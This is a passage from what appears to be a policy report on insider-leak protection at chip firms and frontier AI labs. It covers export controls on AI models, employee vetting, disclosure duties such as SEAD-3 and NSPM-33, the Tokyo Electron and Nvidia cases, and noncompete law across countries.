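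The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also said in three published opinions that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or code is transferred. One of the regulations the letter cited deals with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the licence requirement applied to every foreign person. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

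Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Fox Business) reports that Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this included deemed exports. According to a letter seen by Reuters and described by DW, Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. The head of the Commerce bureau responsible later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the June 12 letter and hadn't needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The department could therefore send another such letter to any lab with as little warning.

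The 120 days ran out on October 3. Two months later, the NSA said it was working with AI labs against foreign intelligence services targeting "their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The agency mentioned neither NSPM-11 nor vetting. Labs still have no published federal standard for how to treat foreign staff, though it would be natural for some of this work to stay secret.

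### A passport test or an individual one

Barring people by nationality would be simpler than vetting them. The Information reported that administration officials had considered denying foreign employees at US labs access to frontier models, and that industry objections kept the idea out of a June executive order on AI.

Eleven senators made the best-known case for a ban in January 2026, when they asked the Energy Secretary to keep Chinese citizens out of the US national laboratories. Their central argument was that Chinese law requires citizens to help the intelligence services (New Kerala, *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs*, 2026). They also wrote that vetting can't reliably identify members of the Chinese Communist Party and that the number of cases can overwhelm the department's screeners (The Washington Times, 2026). As many as 3,200 Chinese nationals had received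 approval for access in recent years.

The senators were writing about government laboratories, but their argument also applies to frontier labs and is stronger than a general suspicion of foreigners. Vetting examines a person's past. It can't predict whether an official who knows where a researcher's parents live will pressure her next year, even if she is honest and has a clean record. US investigators also can't count on Beijing to confirm a job history or release bank records. A ban avoids both problems. It is also quick, requires no questions about debts or divorces, and can't be evaded with a well-prepared life story, although a false passport might work.

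Citizenship is only a rough guide to who can be pressured. An American citizen with parents in Chengdu is much easier to pressure through family than a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in Toronto. SEAD-4's foreign-influence guideline accounts for this by covering citizens with relatives abroad. A ban on Chinese staff also misses leaks that have nothing to do with China. In October 2026, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly planting a listening device in a company meeting room, and the Justice Department alleged contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. And any researcher the ban turns away can go to a foreign competitor.

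Individual vetting is the better general rule, but cases where the facts can't be checked need another rule. Existing law already provides a limited one. The State Department's policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals to access military technical data, so Just Security expects labs to keep these employees out of work meant to get weapons information from a model, such as some chemical and biological tests, while letting them use models for other work. This is still a nationality rule and will be unfair to some people, but it restricts only certain tasks, so they can still have a career in the field.

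### California's right to see the file

Most US frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act restricts secret background checks. An employer that buys a report on someone's character or background from an outside firm must disclose in writing what the inquiry will cover, get the person's written permission, and give them a chance to request a copy.

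Giving the candidate a copy of the report is a minor chore for an ordinary reference check. But a report on foreign influence might reveal which front company the investigators had identified or how they traced a payment. A real agent could ask for a copy and learn what to hide next time. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a nonpartisan organisation concerned with economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that companies may skip such checks because a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't go to the candidate.

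The first privacy argument for the law is that investigators can mistake one person for another. Thousands of people have names that are written "Wei Zhang" in Roman letters, and an investigator who attributes the wrong one's army research post to a job applicant can end that applicant's chances. If the applicant never sees the report, nobody will correct it, and the next employer may buy the same one. Researchers of Chinese origin would bear most of these errors. Notice also discourages employers from collecting information they don't need, such as a candidate's medical history or politics. Any information they collect can leak. In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on more than 21 million people, which could be used for blackmail.

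Just Security suggests two options. Government agencies could hold the sensitive material under an NSPM-11 partnership and send the lab only a recommendation about access, or Congress could override the state procedures for a narrow set of AI jobs. The first option would protect intelligence sources, but it could leave a rejected candidate worse off than someone refused a Top Secret clearance, who at least gets a statement of reasons and a hearing. NSPM-11 creates no rights that a private person can enforce. A fair version would give the candidate the gist of the concern ("we have questions about a company you part-owned in 2019") and let an independent reviewer with access to the full file hear the reply. This would give up some secrecy but catch errors such as confusing the candidate with another person named Wei Zhang.

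### Japan and the Netherlands

Since May 2025, a Japanese law on important economic security information has required a background assessment for people, including company employees, who handle designated government information on matters such as critical infrastructure and supply chains. The assessment resembles the American one, with questions about links to espionage or terrorism, criminal record, past handling of information, drugs, mental health, alcohol and finances. It also covers the nationality of close relatives. The person has to consent, and employers may not use a refusal or the result for unrelated personnel decisions. The scheme doesn't cover a chipmaker's own etch recipe if the government doesn't hold it.

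The Dutch government has proposed nearly the opposite. Its draft bill, put out for consultation in 2025, would screen researchers and master's students who want access to sensitive technology at universities and research institutes. The bill would require screening even if the state hasn't classified the knowledge involved, and it names no particular countries. It doesn't cover companies, so a doctoral student in photonics at Eindhoven could need state screening, while an engineer with far more valuable know-how at ASML's headquarters a few kilometres away would face only the checks ASML chose to run.

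Neither model would therefore cover most of the private expertise that such a regime is meant to protect. Japan's limits on how employers use vetting results would be worth copying in any scheme that did cover it.

### Four leakers and 250 false alarms

All of these systems must find a few guilty people among many innocent ones. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, five of whom will one day leak something important. It uses a check that flags 80% of future leakers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

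The check catches four of the five leakers, but it also flags 5% of the other 4,995 employees, or about 250 people. A flagged person therefore has a 1.6% chance (4 ÷ 254) of being a leaker. A manager who dismissed everyone flagged would lose about 250 employees who are not leakers and still miss one leaker.

In its 2003 report on the polygraph, or lie detector, the US National Research Council worked through a similar hypothetical case with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. When the test was set to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 innocent people also failed. When it was set so that only about 40 people failed in total, eight of the ten spies passed. The proportion of guilty people is the same as in the lab, one in a thousand, but the result is worse because the test produces more false accusations. The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening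 federal employees.

A more accurate check would help, but for half of the people flagged in the 5,000-person lab to be real leakers, it could wrongly flag only about one innocent employee in 1,250. The 80% detection rate in the example is also generous, because some future leakers have no hostile intentions when they are hired, which leaves nothing to detect.

A second check helps more. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, it would cut the list to about three leakers and 12 or 13 innocent people, but it would miss another leaker. In practice, it is hard to design two checks whose mistakes are unrelated. A questionnaire and an interview may both flag the same person for having family in Wuhan, so the second check mostly repeats the first.

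Vetting only the 200 people with the highest access would reduce the false alarms from 250 to about ten. If leakers are spread evenly through the company, the chance that a flagged person is a leaker would stay at 1.6%. It would rise only if spies aim for the most sensitive posts, which seems likely for planted candidates and less so for employees who turn later. Continuous vetting would add false alarms, because each new check can wrongly flag someone. If it wrongly flagged a random 5% of honest staff each year, about 40% of them would be flagged at least once in a decade.

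The harm from false alarms depends on how the lab responds to a flag. DCSA charges $1,139 for an enhanced interview, so interviewing all 254 people on the original list would cost about $290,000, a small amount for a frontier lab. Refusing them all access would damage 250 careers to stop four leaks. With odds like these, a flag can justify an interview and perhaps a temporary limit on copying weights, but a refusal should rest on something specific that the person has had a chance to answer.

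## Reporting side jobs and foreign ties during and after employment

Employers and governments rely on people to report outside jobs and foreign ties because vetting before access can't detect a consulting job that an engineer takes three years later. Automated checks may miss the job too if the money goes to an account abroad.

Reporting a side job is a much lighter duty than getting approval for it. An engineer who only has to report can start work once she has sent the form, and it is up to her employer to object. If she needs approval, she has to wait, and an employer that never replies has in effect refused. If the job is banned, she cannot take it even if she reports it. US clearance rules mostly require reporting, company policies mostly require approval, and the rules for publicly funded researchers combine disclosure with one outright ban.

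### Clearance holders

US clearance holders' reporting duties come from Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (SEAD-3). The Director of National Intelligence signed it in December 2016, according to *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, a briefing from the director's office (ODNI). The directive covers contractors' staff as well as officials (Security Executive Agent, 2017), so a chip engineer with a clearance has much the same duties as a Pentagon analyst. Both report to the agency that sponsors their clearance, before a reportable activity starts if they can and otherwise as soon as possible afterwards.

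Everyone with access must report private foreign travel, any contact with a foreign intelligence service, and continuing ties to foreigners that involve affection, personal obligation or intimacy. A chat with a stranger at a trade fair doesn't count unless they exchange personal information. People with Secret access must also report foreign passports, arrests and attempts to extract classified information from them. Only people with Top Secret access, or Q access, the Energy Department's equivalent, must report "direct involvement in foreign business", foreign bank accounts, foreign property and windfalls of $10,000 or more.

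Travel is the only item on these lists that needs approval. An agency can refuse a private trip that it considers an unacceptable risk. For everything else, SEAD-3 requires a report, which the agency must analyse and act on if necessary. A person who doesn't report can lose their clearance.

The lists have some surprising gaps. An engineer with Secret access can advise a foreign company without reporting the business itself, although she may have to report her ties to its founder. None of the lists includes a second job with an American company, even a direct competitor of her employer. Agencies can add requirements, but SEAD-3 is meant to protect government secrets, so an employer that wants to protect its own secrets has to write its own policy.

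### Researchers on public grants

National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), issued in January 2021, required US research funding agencies to standardise what applicants disclose. Senior people on a proposal list their jobs and appointments, paid or unpaid, and every source of support for their research, foreign or domestic, including laboratory space and staff. They send this to the funding agency through their university or company and update it while the grant runs. An institution that discovers an omission on an active National Science Foundation grant has 30 days to correct it.

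The common disclosure form has a separate test for consulting. A researcher must list a consulting job if it involves doing research, or if it relates to her field and could affect her funding, time or scientific integrity. She must also list any consulting job, however short, if the client's contract requires her to hide the relationship. This last condition is clever because a demand for secrecy is a warning sign she can see without knowing who owns the client.

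Foreign talent recruitment programmes, such as China's Thousand Talents Plan, offer researchers money, posts or laboratories in return for work that benefits the sponsoring state. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars people in "malign" programmes from federally funded research projects. To count as malign, a programme must offer a benefit in exchange for an objectionable commitment, such as transferring intellectual property without permission, recruiting others or concealing membership. Its sponsor must also be in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or appear on certain US government lists. Researchers certify when they apply for funding, and again each year, that they don't belong to such a programme.

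An agency that finds a false or missing disclosure can reject the proposal, stop the grant or bar the researcher from future funding. A knowingly false statement can also be a crime. Few engineers at private chip firms fill in these forms, because the rules apply only if their employer takes a federal research award.

### Company policies

Most chip firms and frontier labs rely on conflict-of-interest policies that form part of the employment contract. Listed companies publish a code of conduct but usually keep the detailed procedures internal, and labs publish less. A typical policy requires staff to declare outside jobs, board seats, advisory roles and sizeable investments in competitors, suppliers or customers. Employees normally need approval from a manager and the legal department before taking on an outside role, and many firms also make staff confirm each year that their declarations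 are complete. Working for a direct competitor is usually forbidden.

| System | What people must declare | Who receives it and when | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance holders (SEAD-3) | Close foreign ties and travel at every level; foreign business only at Top Secret or Q | The sponsoring agency, beforehand if possible | Review or loss of the clearance; refusal of a trip |
| Researchers on federal grants (NSPM-33 and related law) | Appointments, research support and some consulting; membership of a malign talent programme is banned | The funding agency, through the institution, on applying and during the grant | Rejection, loss of the grant, a funding ban or prosecution |
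| Typical company policy | Outside jobs, board seats, advisory work and some investments | The manager and legal department, before starting | Approval, conditions, refusal or dismissal |

### A foreign start-up makes an offer

Suppose a chip-packaging engineer at an American firm has Top Secret access for a defence project. A start-up in Singapore offers her $3,000 a month for two advisory calls. She enters the client's name, the pay, the hours and the subject on her employer's outside-activity form. She attaches the draft contract, which gives the start-up ownership of any invention that comes out of the calls.

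The engineer's manager checks whether the side job's hours will interfere with her work and whether the start-up's product overlaps with the firm's. A lawyer objects to the start-up's invention clause because the engineer has already promised her inventions in this field to her employer. The lawyer also searches the Singapore company register and finds that the largest shareholder is a fund in Hong Kong, which the engineer didn't know. The start-up has to disclose who invested in the fund. The firm's export-control staff then ask what she would discuss with the start-up, since explaining controlled technology to a foreign company can itself require a licence.

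Meanwhile the firm's security officer passes her report to the agency that sponsors her clearance. If she worked at an Energy Department laboratory, she would use form DOE F 272.2. Berkeley Lab's *Clearance Reporting* directs its staff to that form. For foreign business, SEAD-3 requires only three details: the nature of the involvement, the countries and the name of the company. An agency that collects only these details won't learn about the pay or the Hong Kong fund unless an analyst follows up.

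ODNI's *Frequently Asked Questions for Departments and Agencies* explains that the agency's own security office investigates and judges such reports. SEAD-3 sets no deadline for the office to reply and doesn't require the engineer to wait for an answer. But the clearance guidelines treat work for a foreign company as a possible conflict, so she would be unwise to start before she hears back. If the agency objects, dropping the work right away will make it easier for her to keep her clearance.

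If the start-up names the fund's investors and they are two Singaporean families, the engineer's employer could approve the work for a year, limit her to published methods, strike out the invention clause and require a new declaration if the ownership changes. If the main investor were a Chinese toolmaker, the employer would probably refuse. The engineer's form would be nearly the same in both cases. A system that only collects forms is weak because the outcome depends on what the lawyer found in the company register.

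### Tokyo Electron and the limits of a form

A senior executive's case at the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron involved this kind of ownership. *Chip toolmaker Tokyo Electron cuts ties with executive linked to Chinese rivals* (Parashuraman, Reuters, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company found links between Jay Chen, a leading figure in its China business, and investment vehicles backing Chinese competitors. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. TrendForce's *TEL Fined $5M in TSMC Trade Secrets Case* (2026) gives a fuller summary, which describes corporate filings that connect a partnership involving Chen's wife to the founding of Suzhou WST, a supplier to Tokyo Electron.

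WST later began developing its own track systems, the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive material and develop the printed pattern. Tokyo Electron has about 90% of the world market for them. WST's prototype dates from 2022, according to the filings, but Tokyo Electron said it learned of the family-linked investments only in autumn 2024. According to the same summary, Chen also co-founded Britech, another Chinese equipment maker, whose largest shareholder is a company registered under his wife's name.

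Tokyo Electron reportedly removed him from his post in February 2025 and kept him as an adviser until his contract expired that September. The company's announcement described the change as a reassignment. The case shows that a major toolmaker could go roughly two years without knowing that people close to one of its top managers had money in an emerging rival. It doesn't prove that he lied on a form, since neither account identifies a disclosure rule that he broke.

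A vague question makes this more likely. SEAD-3 doesn't define "direct involvement in foreign business", and a spouse's shareholding arguably falls outside it. A company form that asks only about "outside employment" would miss investments. A better form would specify whose interests must be reported, such as those of the employee, a spouse and any company they control, and set a reporting threshold for shareholdings, perhaps 1% of a private company. It would also cover suppliers, because a supplier can become a competitor, as WST reportedly did.

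Better disclosure questions only help if employees answer honestly. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, didn't declare his roles at Chinese companies, and a more precise form might not have changed that. An employer can check declarations against company registers, conference programmes and patent filings. Checking 20,000 employees and their relatives would be intrusive and would produce many false matches between people with similar names. It is much easier to defend checking only the 50 people who run foreign subsidiaries or choose suppliers, a group that would have included Chen.

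### When honesty is expensive

People also keep quiet about side jobs because declaring them can cost money. The Singapore start-up offers the engineer $36,000 a year, so if we assume a 30% chance that her employer refuses permission, declaring the job costs her $10,800 a year on average. If her employer discovers only 2% of undeclared jobs each year, then, leaving conscience aside, she is better off declaring only if the penalty for hiding the job is worth more than $540,000 to her. If it discovers 20%, a penalty of $54,000 is enough. Losing a well-paid job might cost her that much within months, so better checking deters concealment more than harsher punishment does.

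Researchers may also fear that a truthful but late declaration will look like a confession, especially after US prosecutions of scientists over incomplete disclosures. The clearance guidelines partly address this by counting it in people's favour if they promptly correct an omission before anyone confronts them. Companies could offer firmer protection, for instance by accepting late declarations once a year without discipline unless the outside work itself did harm. They would forgive some people who don't deserve it, but they would learn about jobs they would otherwise have missed.

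Slow approval can also discourage reporting. An engineer who waits three months for permission to give one paid talk will be tempted not to ask next time. An employer can avoid this by approving harmless kinds of work, such as teaching an evening class, in advance and promising a decision on other requests within, say, ten working days.

### Nvidia and reporting at the top

SEAD-3 exempts the president, the vice-president, members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and some other senior officials. It does not exempt company executives who hold clearances, but some executives never need a clearance. *A Security Clearance, a CEO, and Unanswered Questions* (The Steady State and Cash, 2026) explains that a contractor may formally exclude certain executives and directors from access to classified material. An excluded executive has no duties under SEAD-3, but may know more of the company's own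 secrets than any of its cleared engineers.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that he had received a security clearance "in the past", according to a New York Times report quoted by Slashdot (2026). He had not reported his relationship with a Chinese businesswoman whom the US government believes to be an intelligence asset. He believed he didn't have to disclose her on the clearance form, and said his attorneys had told him so.

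WXYZ's *Lawmakers accuse Nvidia CEO of 'willful blindness' to national security risks* (2026) reported that Huang told lawmakers he did not believe she was a Chinese spy. He also said he did not believe he had given her sensitive information and that the government had never warned him about her.

Two days before the hearing, he gave a less definite answer in a closed interview. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee majority's summary, *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he did not recall whether he had disclosed the relationship, what level of clearance he had held or whether he had received training. The majority believes the terms of his clearance required disclosure. CIA Director John Ratcliffe also said he should have reported the relationship, but declined to discuss the clearance further, according to Republic World's *CIA Chief Flags China's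 Intelligence Links In Nvidia Chip Controversy* (2026).

As Huang described it, his attorneys' advice concerned the form. SEAD-3 separately requires people to report for as long as they have access, so a relationship can become reportable even if the original form didn't call for it. CNN's sources, cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Huang held clearance allowing him access to US nuclear secrets until 2026*, say his clearance dated from 2019 and was at the Q level, which carries the most extensive reporting duties. Whether he broke them depends on facts that are not public, including the nature of the contact at each stage and what he told his attorneys. Following legal advice doesn't remove the duty, though it could bear on whether he acted in good faith.

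SEAD-3 also required the agency that sponsored him to explain the reporting rules when he got access and to repeat the training every year. A Q clearance typically lasts five years, so his would have come up for renewal in 2024. The Jerusalem Post adds that his appointment to a presidential science board in March 2026 would have brought further scrutiny. If nobody trained him or asked about foreign contacts on those occasions, he was not the only one at fault.

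Officials and unnamed sources have given different accounts of when Jensen Huang lost his security clearance. In late November, CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang still has security clearance, sources say* (2026) reported that he still had it. CBS News' *Jensen Huang said he wasn't sure if he still has security clearance* (2026) later reported that it had ended when he resigned in November and that he had not regained it by December 4. Inquisitr's *Wright says Jensen Huang 'quite unlikely' to get clearance back* (2026) reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright agreed it ended with Huang's departure and called a new one "quite unlikely".

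Yet Nvidia's board had reinstated him on November 23, after the US government assured it that his return posed no national security risk (McKenzie, 2026, *Congress Presses Ahead with Nvidia National Security Investigations*). The two positions can be reconciled, since running a chip company doesn't require access to nuclear secrets. But a junior engineer who saw the government reassure the board and doubt the clearance would struggle to tell how seriously officials take a missing report.

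Reporting inside the company also appears to have failed. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, believes that Huang withheld information from him, according to *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), another summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's majority. General counsels are badly placed to question a chief executive who can end their careers. The chief executive's declarations should therefore go to independent board members, and reports about a clearance should go straight to the agency. US stock exchanges already apply part of this idea by allowing only the board, or in some cases one of its committees, to waive a listed company's code of conduct for a senior executive, and by requiring the company to disclose the waiver.

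### Legal limits on banning second jobs

Employers can't always ban the side jobs they require workers to report. In Washington State, home to Microsoft and Amazon, employers can't stop workers who earn less than twice the state minimum wage from taking a second job, freelancing or running a business. In 2026 that threshold is $34.26 an hour, or about $71,000 a year for full-time work. An employer can still object if the second job raises safety problems or interferes with reasonable scheduling, and workers still owe their employer the ordinary duty of loyalty.

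The state's Supreme Court read that last exception narrowly in *David v. Freedom Vans* (2025). The employer had barred its staff from helping any competitor in any way. The court held that the duty of loyalty doesn't automatically justify such a broad ban on workers paid below the threshold. A chip technician paid below it may therefore have more freedom to take weekend work than a better-paid engineer, whom the statute doesn't protect. A rule that only requires workers to declare side jobs is probably still lawful, since it restricts nobody, unless the employer uses the declarations to punish people.

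California refuses to enforce most noncompete clauses, but a worker there can't help a competitor while still employed. In *Techno Lite v. Emcod* (2020), a California appeal court enforced two employees' promises not to compete with their employer while they worked for it. A frontier lab in San Francisco can therefore forbid its researchers to advise a rival, but it generally can't stop them from joining that rival after they resign.

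European Union law starts from the opposite presumption. A 2019 directive on working conditions requires member states to stop employers from prohibiting work for others outside working hours, but allows restrictions on objective grounds such as business confidentiality and conflicts of interest. ASML could refuse to let a lithography engineer advise a rival toolmaker, but would find it harder to justify stopping the engineer from teaching mathematics on Saturdays. Japan's labour ministry took a similar approach in 2018, when it rewrote its model work rules to permit side jobs while letting employers restrict those that could expose trade secrets or help a competitor.

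### Reporting a new job after leaving

A duty to report can also continue after someone resigns. *Former Intelligence Employees Must Report Foreign Jobs*, a 2015 post by the Federation of American Scientists, describes a US law covering intelligence staff with access to information about sources and methods. For two years after leaving, they had to tell their old agency about any job with a foreign government, but they could still take it.

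Congress tightened these rules in 2022, after Reuters revealed in 2019 that former US intelligence operatives had helped the United Arab Emirates hack its opponents. The amendments extended reporting to five years and barred former staff who had held covered posts from working for foreign governments for 30 months unless they got a waiver. They also permanently barred them from working for certain governments, including those of China and Russia. The law also covers work for companies that a foreign government controls or mostly finances, which matters for technical experts because a state programme may hire them through a private firm.

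No general US law puts similar duties on private chip engineers or AI researchers, but an employment contract can require them to name any new employer for, say, a year after they leave. An honest engineer could comply with a short email. The old employer could then remind her which information is still confidential, cancel any access it had forgotten, and write to the new employer. A specific letter sent on her first day would make it easier to prove later that the new employer had reason to know it was receiving trade secrets. xAI's claim against OpenAI partly failed on that point. A threatening letter, though, could scare the new employer into withdrawing the job.

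Reporting could replace a ban for most ordinary moves between two companies in the same country. The old employer learns where the engineer now works and can ask a court to stop particular work if it has evidence of a leak. The engineer keeps her income in the meantime. However, she could reveal a secret in her first week, before anyone has read her report. If the secret will stay valuable for only a few months, an old employer worried about this could pay her to wait before starting the new job.

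Reporting does much less against recruitment by a foreign state. Engineers who worked under false names in the Shenzhen laboratory were unlikely to send their former employers a change-of-job notice. They might have ignored a ban too, but a ban gives officials grounds to act before the work starts and gives hesitant recruits a clear reason to refuse. The 30-month rule for intelligence staff is an example of a narrow ban. It covers only particular employers and posts, and people can apply for a waiver, so a former analyst can still work for nearly any private company at home.

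## Noncompete clauses and the legal limits on them

A noncompete clause bars a person from working for a competitor for a set time after leaving, which is much stricter than requiring them to report the new job. An engineer who never joins a rival has little reason to share a former employer's chip recipe with it, so a clause can prevent leaks that nobody would have detected. It also blocks job changes that would have harmed no one. Courts and legislatures weigh these effects very differently. A judge in Seoul may hold a memory-chip designer to a two-year clause that a judge in San Francisco wouldn't enforce at all.

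### From signature to court order

A researcher at the South Korean chipmaker SK hynix designed high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that feed data to AI processors. Every year from 2015, the researcher signed a pledge not to join a competitor for two years after leaving. When resigning in July 2022, the researcher also signed a noncompete agreement that named the American memory maker Micron, and then joined Micron as an executive.

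SK hynix confirmed the move and went to court in August 2023, according to Asia Economy's *SK Hynix Former Researcher Who Joined US Micron Granted Injunction* (2024). The Seoul Central District Court ordered the researcher to stay away from Micron until July 26, 2024, or pay 10 million won (roughly $7,000) for each day of violation. When the order was reported in March 2024, more than 19 of the 24 months had passed.

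This was a provisional injunction, an urgent order that a court can make before a full trial. The employer has to persuade the judge that the clause is probably valid and that waiting would cause harm that money can't repair. Employers can show such harm fairly easily in chip cases. In a dispute involving the screen maker Samsung Display, the same court noted that a two-year clause would probably expire before a final judgment.

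An employer can also sue for money. Eternal Materials, a Taiwanese company, had an employee who knew its formulas for the base material of circuit boards. His 2022 contract promised him half his annual salary for each year of a noncompete and set the penalty for a breach at 24 times his last monthly pay. The day after he left in May 2024, the company sent him a letter that imposed a one-year noncompete and named employers he couldn't join. It later sued for the penalty, but the Taoyuan District Court (2025) dismissed the claim.

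An employer may fail to get an interim order even if it pays the former employee throughout the noncompete period. A trading firm in Taipei was paying a former researcher NT$75,000 a month under an 18-month noncompete when it accused him of competing. The Taiwan High Court (2024) dismissed the firm's appeal over an interim order against him.

Precise wording improves an employer's chances of enforcing a noncompete clause. The Seoul court upheld the SK hynix clause partly because it named the forbidden companies and stated how long the ban lasted. Asia Economy's *Never Go to OO Company or XX Corporation* reports that more South Korean firms now list their rivals because judges are stricter about vague phrases such as "same industry".

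### Other ways to protect the same secrets

Employers have several other tools, most of which let the person start at a rival straight away.

| Tool | What it stops | Can the person join a rival at once? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | Using or revealing secret information | Yes |
| Ban on poaching colleagues | Recruiting former teammates | Yes |
| Noncompete clause | Working for a competitor for a set time | No |
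| Garden leave | Working for anyone else while still on the payroll | No |
| Court order against threatened misuse of trade secrets | Whatever the judge thinks necessary, from one task to the whole job | Usually, with limits |

A ban on poaching matters in chipmaking because one engineer rarely knows a whole process, so a rival may need to hire several. Garden leave differs from a noncompete clause in that the person is still an employee, with a salary and a duty of loyalty, but no longer has access to the work.

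Wu (2026), in *Taiwan: Trade Secret Protection Beyond Noncompete Clauses*, explains that Taiwan's courts treat trade secret orders as independent of noncompete clauses. This helped TSMC when Liang Mong-song, one of its former research directors, went to Samsung. In 2015, Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld an order that kept him out of Samsung until the end of that year, although his noncompete clause had expired long before.

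The US federal trade secrets statute lets judges block threatened misuse of trade secrets, but they can't bar someone from a job merely because of what the person knows. Some state courts accept the "inevitable disclosure" argument that nobody could do the new job without using the old employer's secrets, but California's courts reject it.

The February 2026 ruling in xAI's trade secret case against OpenAI shows how much an employer has to prove. One engineer had allegedly taken xAI's source code about a month before starting at OpenAI. The judge held that possessing secrets isn't the same as misusing them, and that xAI hadn't alleged that he used the code in his new job (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). If he had been bound by a valid noncompete clause, xAI would only have had to prove that he had gone to work for OpenAI.

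### Who may be bound, for how long and at what price

| Place | Who may be bound | Longest term | Pay during the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Staff with access to trade secrets | 2 years | At least 50% of the average monthly wage |
| China | Senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality | 2 years | Official guidance: at least 30% of average pay, or 50% if the bar exceeds a year |
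| South Korea | No fixed group; courts look at the person's post and knowledge | No fixed limit; 2 years is common | No fixed rate |
| United Kingdom | Anyone, if the employer has a legitimate interest to protect | No fixed limit; rarely over 12 months | None required |
| California | Nobody, apart from narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business | None | Does not arise |
| Washington State | People earning above about $127,000; nobody from June 30, 2027 | Normally 18 months | Base salary, if the employer laid the person off |
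| Massachusetts | Most salaried staff, unless laid off or dismissed without cause | Normally 12 months | 50% of salary, or another agreed benefit |
| Texas | Anyone, if the clause is reasonable and part of a valid agreement | No fixed limit | None required |
| Florida | Under a 2025 law, people earning over twice the local average | 4 years | None required |

Taiwan's Labor Standards Act sets four conditions for a noncompete clause, according to AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan Restricts Enforceability of Noncompetes* (2017). The employer must have a proper business interest to protect, the employee must have had access to its trade secrets, the clause must be reasonable in length, area and scope, and the employer must pay reasonable compensation. A term longer than two years is reduced to two, but a clause that fails any other condition is void. Compensation must be at least half the employee's pay,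 and Lee and Li note that it must also cover the person's living expenses. Payments made during employment don't count toward it.

Before 2025, Chinese courts tended to favour employers over workers' freedom to choose a job, according to the Japanese trade agency JETRO. In July 2025, the Supreme People's Court published an interpretation that introduced what China Briefing's *Non-Compete Agreements in China* calls a proportionality test, which ties a clause's scope, area and length to the secrets the employee actually knew. The interpretation also lets employers claim the agreed damages from an employee who competes with them before leaving, according to Morgan Lewis' *Noncompetes in China* (2025).

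In September 2025, the labour ministry followed with detailed guidance, *企业实施竞业限制合规指引*. It tells companies to consider access limits and encryption first, and not to bind anyone who has only general industry skills. A nationwide or worldwide clause needs a full explanation in the contract. The penalty for a breach should generally not exceed five times the total compensation. If the company goes three months without paying, the worker is free to join a competitor. HSF Kramer's *PRC compliance guidelines for non-compete restraints* points out that the guidance isn't legally binding, so its effect depends on how far judges and arbitrators follow it.

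### South Korea's four orders

*Non-Compete Agreement in Korea* (Sohn, 2024) lists six factors that South Korean judges weigh, taken from a 2010 Supreme Court decision: the employer's interest, the employee's position, the clause's length and scope, compensation, the circumstances of the departure and the public interest. These factors leave plenty of room for disagreement, as four court orders about memory chips show.

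In 2023, a court stopped a former Samsung researcher from working for Micron and found the two-year noncompete clause reasonable, according to *Η μεγάλη αρπαγή ταλέντων στα chips* (Νιάκα, 2026), a Greek report on the competition for chip engineers. Sohn describes what appears to be the same order, dated May 24, 2023, without naming the companies. The researcher had spent 24 years at the company designing DRAM, the main memory in computers and phones. The clause barred work for ten competitors and provided no separate payment. The judge still upheld it, taking into account the incentives and promotion opportunities the researcher had received on the job and the company's offers to stay. The court also had a public interest to protect, because DRAM design below 30 nanometres was a national core technology.

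A court also enforced the SK hynix researcher's noncompete clause in early 2024. But in January 2026 the Seoul Central District Court refused to stop another SK hynix HBM designer from working at Samsung, which the designer had joined after six months at a university. It held that a two-year bar was excessive and that a worker needs enough compensation to cover the loss it causes. This designer had received no explicit payment for signing. IPG Legal, a Seoul law firm, thought SK hynix could easily have avoided this mistake by labelling part of a pay rise as compensation for the clause.

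Six months later, a court in Suwon heard a case involving two former Samsung designers of NAND flash, memory that keeps data when the power is off. They had told Samsung they were leaving to study, then joined SK hynix. Asia Economy's *Going to SK hynix?* (2026) reports that the court counted this against them and gave weight to the involvement of national core technology, but shortened the noncompete period from two years to 18 months.

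The orders differ most on pay. The 2023 court accepted past rewards in place of a payment, while the January 2026 court wanted compensation for the noncompete restriction itself. The later view is fairer, because a bonus for past work doesn't cover living costs during two years without a job.

### Notice periods at UK labs

In the United Kingdom, a noncompete clause is void unless the employer shows that it protects a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets, and goes no further than reasonably necessary. Judges can delete words from a clause but won't rewrite it, so an employer whose clause is too broad may be unable to enforce any of it. In 2016, the Court of Appeal enforced a 12-month clause against an engineer on a secret Dyson project who tried to join the carmaker Tesla. In November 2025, the government consulted on reform options that included a cap on the length of noncompetes and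 an outright ban.

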